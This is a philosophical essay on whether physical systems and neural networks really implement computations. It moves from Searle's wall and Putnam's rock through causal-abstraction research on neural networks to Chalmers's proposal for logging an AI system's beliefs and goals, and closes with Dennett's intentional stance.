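Searle said the Chinese room had shown that semantics is not intrinsic to syntax, and he later added that syntax is not intrinsic to physics. He thought he should have seen the second point ten years earlier. In an exchange in The New York Review of Books, he called it different from the Chinese room argument but "a natural extension" of it.

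The Chinese room is an argument against strong AI, while the new argument is against what Searle called cognitivism, the view that the brain is a digital computer. Someone could accept everything Searle said about the room, decide that thoughts get their meaning from contact with the world, and still believe that the brain processes those thoughts by computation. Searle said this belief had no clear sense, rather than that it was false, because nothing about the brain could make it true.

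The operator in the Chinese room consciously follows the program's rules, and those rules explain what he does. Searle therefore accepted that a human who works through a program really has a "program level", whereas a machine has one only relative to its users. This does not weaken the Chinese room argument, because the operator has something the computer lacks and still understands no Chinese.

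But the new argument conflicts with something else Searle wrote in 1990. In *Scientific American*, he allowed that symbols in a running machine can cause the program's next step. In the address, he said that 0s and 1s "have no causal powers at all", because they exist only in the eyes of the beholder. If the address is right, the causal structure that critics of his third axiom appeal to belongs to the hardware, and the program adds nothing to it.

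*Searle's Wall* objects that on this account nothing computes anything, and even a personal computer does not run its programs. Searle would answer that it does run them, relative to its users. That answer is odd when the computer is sorting files overnight in an empty office, although he could reply that its owner's purposes still count while she is asleep.

### Putnam's rock

Searle gave no proof that his wall was running WordStar, but Hilary Putnam, who helped found functionalism and later turned against it, had published a proof of a similar claim in 1988. Chalmers explains the proof and replies to it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996).

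A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for which state follows which. Putnam's example has two states, A and B, and switches back and forth between them. To show that a rock implements this automaton from 12:00 to 12:07, he proceeds roughly as follows:

1. Divide the time into seven minutes, and call the range of physical states the rock passes through in each minute *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on. Radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing the rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same total state twice and these ranges don't overlap.
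2. Say that the rock is in state *a* whenever it is in *s*₁, *s*₃, *s*₅ or *s*₇, and in state *b* whenever it is in *s*₂, *s*₄ or *s*₆.
3. Let *a* stand for A and *b* for B.

| Minute beginning | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition of the rock | *s*₁ | *s*₂ | *s*₃ | *s*₄ | *s*₅ | *s*₆ | *s*₇ |
| State of the automaton | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

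The rock has gone through the same sequence as the automaton. Grouping the minutes differently would match it to any other sequence, so Putnam concluded that every ordinary physical object implements every automaton of this kind. If implementing the right automaton were enough for having a mind, rocks would have minds. That would be an objection to strong AI that doesn't depend on the Chinese room.

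### What the rock would have done

Chalmers objects that the rule "A is followed by B" is about what *would* happen whenever the machine was in state A, and Putnam has described only what did happen. If somebody had kicked the rock at 12:03, it might have entered a state that belongs to neither *a* nor *b*. The automaton might also have further states, C and D, that it didn't enter during those seven minutes, and nothing about the rock corresponds to them. Putnam has matched the rock to a *trace* of the automaton, the list of states it passes through on one occasion. Chalmers doesn't rely on the objection that *a* and *b* aren't natural states of a rock, because it is hard to say objectively which states are natural.

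Chalmers then partly repairs Putnam's proof. Suppose the rock contains a clock, a part that reliably goes through a series of states whatever happens around it. Suppose it also has a dial, a part that stays wherever it is set, such as a scratch on the surface. The clock makes the sequence reliable, and the dial's other settings can stand for states the automaton could have started in but didn't. With these two parts, a rock implements every automaton that takes no input. Chalmers concludes that such automata are too simple to describe a mind. Once started, they can only follow a fixed sequence, whereas a person would have acted differently if the world had been different.

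An automaton that takes input must be able to respond correctly even to inputs it never receives, which a rock can't do. But a machine can meet this requirement and still count as doing a computation it doesn't carry out. Suppose one machine prints 0 whatever number you give it, and a second works out whether the number is prime, then prints 0 either way. If the first machine also has a dial and keeps a record of every input, its record will be in a different state after every possible series of inputs. We can then label each state with what the second machine would have been doing at that point, and the first machine counts as testing for primes.

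Chalmers's solution requires the *parts* of the automaton's state to match separate parts of the physical system, each affecting the others as the program specifies. In a fake implementation, every part would then have to record the previous state of all the parts. A system with three parts would triple in size at every step, reaching about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size after a hundred steps. No real object could grow this much. Chalmers admits that such a system is still logically possible and that his definition wrongly counts it as an implementation, so the definition needs a further condition that he can't yet state.

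Jack Copeland came to a similar view by asking how anyone would find WordStar in a wall. Scheutz (1998) explains in *Do Walls Compute After All?* that one would have to record a real computer's internal states as it runs WordStar, then label the wall's states to match. All the computing would have happened in the computer. Copeland therefore required that nobody choose the labels after the event, and that the labels correctly imply what the system would have done in other circumstances. Scheutz thought even these conditions were too weak, and constructed a labelling of an ordinary object that he said met both. He concluded only that nobody yet had an adequate definition of implementation, not that Searle was right.

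### Can unused possibilities matter?

Some critics doubt that events which never happened could determine whether something has a mind. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, argues that over a limited period every ordinary object implements the trace of an automaton running a particular program, which is a weaker result than Putnam's. If a conscious machine and a rock go through the same trace, it is puzzling how the machine's unused abilities could make it conscious while the rock feels nothing. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) likewise notes that anyone who claims experience depends on what a system could have done needs to explain how.

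This is a much bigger difficulty for computational theories of *experience* than for theories of understanding, since a pain seems to be happening now, whatever else might have happened. If a man answers "no" when you ask whether the customer ate the burnt hamburger, but would have answered "no" to any question, he has not understood you. We judge whether people understand partly by how they would have answered other questions, so it isn't strange to apply the same test to a machine.

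The requirement about what would have happened therefore answers the wall example, as Searle expected some such requirement would. His claim that syntax is relative to an observer needs a different reply. Suppose a gate puts out 7 volts when both its inputs are at 7 volts, and 4 volts otherwise. It is an AND gate if 7 volts counts as 1, but an OR gate if 4 volts counts as 1, because the output is then 1 whenever at least one input is. Nothing in the wires makes either description the correct one. But no choice of digits can make it a gate that checks whether its two inputs are the same, because such a gate gives each of its answers for two of the four possible pairs of inputs, and this one gives 7 volts for only one pair.

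An observer chooses the labels but not which changes in the input lead to which changes in the output. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) likewise argues that causal structure doesn't become relative to an observer just because the labels are. Searle granted much of this when he said that we could discover a pattern in the brain that matched a program. He refused to call the pattern a computation, but functionalists can do without the word, since their theory is about the pattern.

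A remaining difficulty is that one object can have several such patterns at once. Chalmers accepts that a computer running two sufficiently advanced AI programs might have two minds. Shagrir, in *Computation Implementation Cognition*, sees such cases as evidence against the view that implementing the right computation is enough for a mind.

### Swapping states in a network

Researchers can put a neural network into a state it wasn't in and see what it does next, whereas Chalmers could only argue about what a rock would have done. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use such interventions to define precisely what it means for a network to implement an algorithm.

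Their main example is a puzzle that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. You see two pairs of objects and have to say whether the pairs are alike, in the sense that both contain matching objects or neither does. A circle and a circle next to a star and a square should get the answer "no", because only the first pair matches. One algorithm for this has three steps:

1. Check whether the first two objects are the same.
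2. Check whether the second two are the same.
3. Check whether those two results agree.

A network that solves the puzzle might use this algorithm or a quite different one. To find out, researchers guess which of its activations store the result of step 1. They run the network on the example above, but replace those activations with the ones it produces when the first pair is a circle and a star. If the guess is right, the network now has two results of "different", so it should change its answer to "yes", even though the correct answer for the input shapes is still "no". Researchers repeat this with many pairs of inputs and count how often the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

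The general idea is called causal abstraction, and Geiger and colleagues write it as an equation. Let *L* be the network and *H* the algorithm. A map τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a map ω translates changes to the network into changes to the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every change *i* that the researchers are considering,

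τ(Run(*L* changed by *i*)) = Run(*H* changed by ω(*i*))

Changing the network and then translating the result gives the same outcome as translating the change and then running the algorithm. This is a testable version of Chalmers's requirement.

In earlier experiments on a network trained to solve the puzzle, Geiger and his co-workers could not find any set of neurons that stored the result of step 1. They succeeded when they first "rotated" the layer, describing its activations along new axes that each mix several neurons. But Putnam's grouping of the rock's states was also a redescription, so researchers who redescribe a network before looking for the algorithm have to decide which redescriptions to allow.

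### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if every redescription is allowed, the test can't fail. Given five assumptions, there is always a map under which the network perfectly implements the algorithm, whatever the algorithm is:

1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, even if the list is endless. This is true of texts.
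2. Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
3. At every layer, there are some activations that would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
5. The network gives the right answers to the task, as the algorithm does.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable for present-day networks but note that the second and third can fail. The second helps explain how such a result is possible. If every input produces different activations, the activations serve as a record of the input, and a complicated enough map can assign to each record whatever the algorithm would have computed. Chalmers's lazy machine could be interpreted as testing for primes in much the same way.

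A map that exists mathematically might still be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train one. On the puzzle about pairs, a complicated map reached over 80 per cent accuracy on a network whose weights were still random. They then tested language models with between 31 million and 410 million weights on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm picks the name based on the order in which the names appear. Only the larger models learned to do this task, but the researchers found a perfect match between the algorithm and untrained models of every size, none of which could do it.

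That goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can already do the task. Copeland's complaint about the wall fits these results well. A network with random weights isn't computing who got the mango, so the map must be computing it.

But one proposed algorithm for the puzzle about pairs matched the network only around 50 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, however the researchers described the network. They suspected that the map they had trained wasn't powerful enough.

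### Which maps should count?

The obvious remedy is to allow only simple maps. Most researchers who study language models already do this, because they assume that networks store information along straight directions, which a rotation is enough to reveal. In the mango experiment, these linear maps came close to a perfect match only for the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose during training roughly as the model's own did. We would hope to see this pattern if the maps find an algorithm in the model instead of supplying it.

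But some networks don't store everything along straight directions. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that store a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's size. A researcher who allows only linear maps will miss this kind of storage, but one who allows any map will find whatever she looks for. Sutter and colleagues, who refer to this dilemma in their paper's title, know of no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be and recommend choosing case by case.

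Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes a network with one direction that carries grammatical number (singular or plural) and affects the output, and an extra neuron that affects nothing. A map can pick out a direction halfway between the two, making them look like a single feature. Changing this feature will change the output, but only because of the part that carries number.

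Testing a map on cases that played no part in choosing it may be better than judging it by its simplicity. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with some names and tested it on sentences with others, the match largely disappeared. They suggest that generalisation should be central to such research. Putnam's labels fail this test because they can't be used to predict what the rock will do at 12:08.

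The theorem shows that successful swaps aren't enough by themselves to establish that a network implements an algorithm, but not that all such claims are equally arbitrary. Some of the earlier evidence still seems to hold. Editing Othello-GPT's internal board had the right effect even for positions that no legal game could produce, which would be very unlikely if the network had merely memorised its training examples.

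### From computation to content

If a network implements the algorithm for comparing pairs, we can naturally describe one of its internal states as meaning "the first two shapes are the same". That description depends on taking the inputs to be shapes, because the algorithm would work just as well if they stood for facial expressions or musical notes. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the inputs and outputs already have meanings, and explain only how the states in between can get theirs. They quote Daniel Dennett's remark that the content of an internal state "is and must be a function of its function in the system". Searle would object that he wanted an explanation of how the inputs and outputs get their meanings in the first place.

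Even if we grant them the inputs, there is another problem, because a state that means something must be able to get it wrong. Suppose the network mistakes one pair of different shapes for a matching pair. If it implements the three-step algorithm, it has misrepresented those shapes. But a slightly longer algorithm, with an exception for that pair, describes the network perfectly, and under that description it has made no mistake. To say that the network erred, we have to prefer the simpler but less accurate description. Geiger and colleagues suggest two reasons for doing so: simpler algorithms may predict better, and the larger system may treat the wrong answer as something to correct. The second reason is stronger, because whether a system corrects its errors doesn't depend on who is describing it.

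### Logging a machine's thoughts

Even a complete list of the concepts active in a model would leave out much of what we want to know. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". We would also need to know whether the system treats a proposition as true or as a goal, because an AI system that believes an earthquake has happened is very different from one that aims to bring one about.

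Philosophers call beliefs, desires and intentions *propositional attitudes*, because each is an attitude to a proposition, such as that it is raining. Chalmers wants researchers to build a "thought logging" system, which would take the facts about an AI system's computations and produce a running list of its attitudes. In his example, a chess program's log shows the goal of winning, then a judgement, with 80 per cent confidence, that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move, and finally the move.

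David Lewis described a forerunner of this project in a 1974 paper. He imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and asked how one could work out from those facts what Karl believed, wanted and meant. Nobody knows that much about a human being, but researchers come close with AI systems, so the task has become practical.

Inferring a system's attitudes from its computations requires a theory of what gives an internal state its content. Chalmers finds two main ideas in the many such theories, information and use. Coelho Mollo and Millière included both in their conditions for grounding. Information works well for perception but badly for things like addition or democracy, which don't stimulate our senses. Use, meaning what a state leads the system to do, works better for these but often doesn't settle which of several possible contents a state has. Many theorists therefore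 combine the two.

Existing methods supply only parts of a log of an AI system's beliefs and goals. Probes rely mainly on what information the system's internal states carry, while interventions rely on how the system uses those states. In one intervention, researchers altered a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, much as someone with that false belief would. But when given the words "Rome has a tower called", it didn't continue with the Eiffel Tower, so any belief it had acquired worked in only one direction. Sparse autoencoders can list concepts but don't show how they combine into propositions, and none of these methods yet does well at telling goals from beliefs. Chalmers expects the project to take decades.

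A log might also have to include facts about the world outside the machine. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the seas contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Someone there who is just like you inside means XYZ by "water", while you mean H₂O. If the same holds for AI systems, nobody could work out a model's beliefs about water from its weights and activations alone. Chalmers suggests that for many purposes a log could avoid the problem by recording something like "the clear liquid around here".

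He also expects the objection that machines have no beliefs to log. He replies that a thermostat plainly has a goal and represents the temperature in *some* sense, and that researchers can study such states without deciding whether they belong to a mind. Searle would allow this, but he would call the result a log of *as-if* beliefs.

### Dennett's vending machine

Dennett rejected the distinction between real and as-if beliefs on which that reply depends. He held that having beliefs is simply a matter of being reliably predictable when treated as a rational agent, an approach he called the *intentional stance*. For example, we can predict that a chess computer will take an undefended queen by assuming that it wants to win and sees that the queen is undefended. On Dennett's view, if such predictions keep succeeding and we have no other equally practical way of making them, the computer really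 does want to win.

The intentional stance has to be justified by its predictions. Without that requirement, we could attribute beliefs to almost anything, as Putnam did with computation. Dennett's own example was a lectern, which one could say believes it is standing in the best place in the world and wants to stay there. He answered that we learn nothing from this description that we didn't already know about how lecterns behave. The requirement is close to the demand that a map between a network and an algorithm should work on new cases.

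Dennett also denied that beliefs are just a convenient fiction. He imagined Martians who could predict everything a stockbroker does by following only the particles in his body. They could foresee each finger movement as he placed an order, but they would miss that a phone call, a letter or a nod to a colleague would have had the same effect on the market. That pattern is real whether or not anybody notices it. As with the rock, the difference lies in what would have happened in other circumstances.

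Dennett attacked original intentionality with the example of an American drinks machine that accepts quarters. If somebody puts in a Panamanian coin of the same size and weight, the machine goes into the same state as it does for a quarter, and we say that it has made a mistake. If a company then ships the machine to Panama to sell drinks for those coins, the same state correctly registers a Panamanian coin, and it would be a mistake if a quarter set it off. Nothing inside the machine has changed, so what the state is about depends on the job people have given the machine.

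Everyone agrees that the drinks machine has only derived intentionality. Dennett argued that ours is derived too, but from natural selection rather than an engineer. On his view, our states are about food or danger because of the functions they served for our ancestors. When those functions don't settle what a state is about, as with the frog that snaps at small dark things, he thought there was no further fact that does.

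Searle could reply that evolution has no purposes, so our thoughts can't derive their meaning from it. An engineer can intend a machine to detect quarters because her own thoughts are already about quarters. If all aboutness were derived from something else's, it is hard to see how there could be any in the first place. This is a good objection to the word "derived", but Dennett can give up the word and keep the idea that aboutness can build up gradually out of processes that have none. Dennett can't easily accommodate Searle's conviction that he knows from his own case what he means by "water", without checking what the mental state did for his ancestors or how well attributing it to him predicts his behaviour.

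Dennett and Searle would disagree even about a perfect thought log. Dennett would say that if the log kept predicting what a model did in new situations, it would be a true account of what the model believed and wanted. Searle would say that it described a machine that behaved exactly as if it had beliefs. He would have to say the same of a perfect log for Karl if Karl were a zombie. That log could be identical to one for a conscious Karl, so no one could tell from the log alone which Karl it described.
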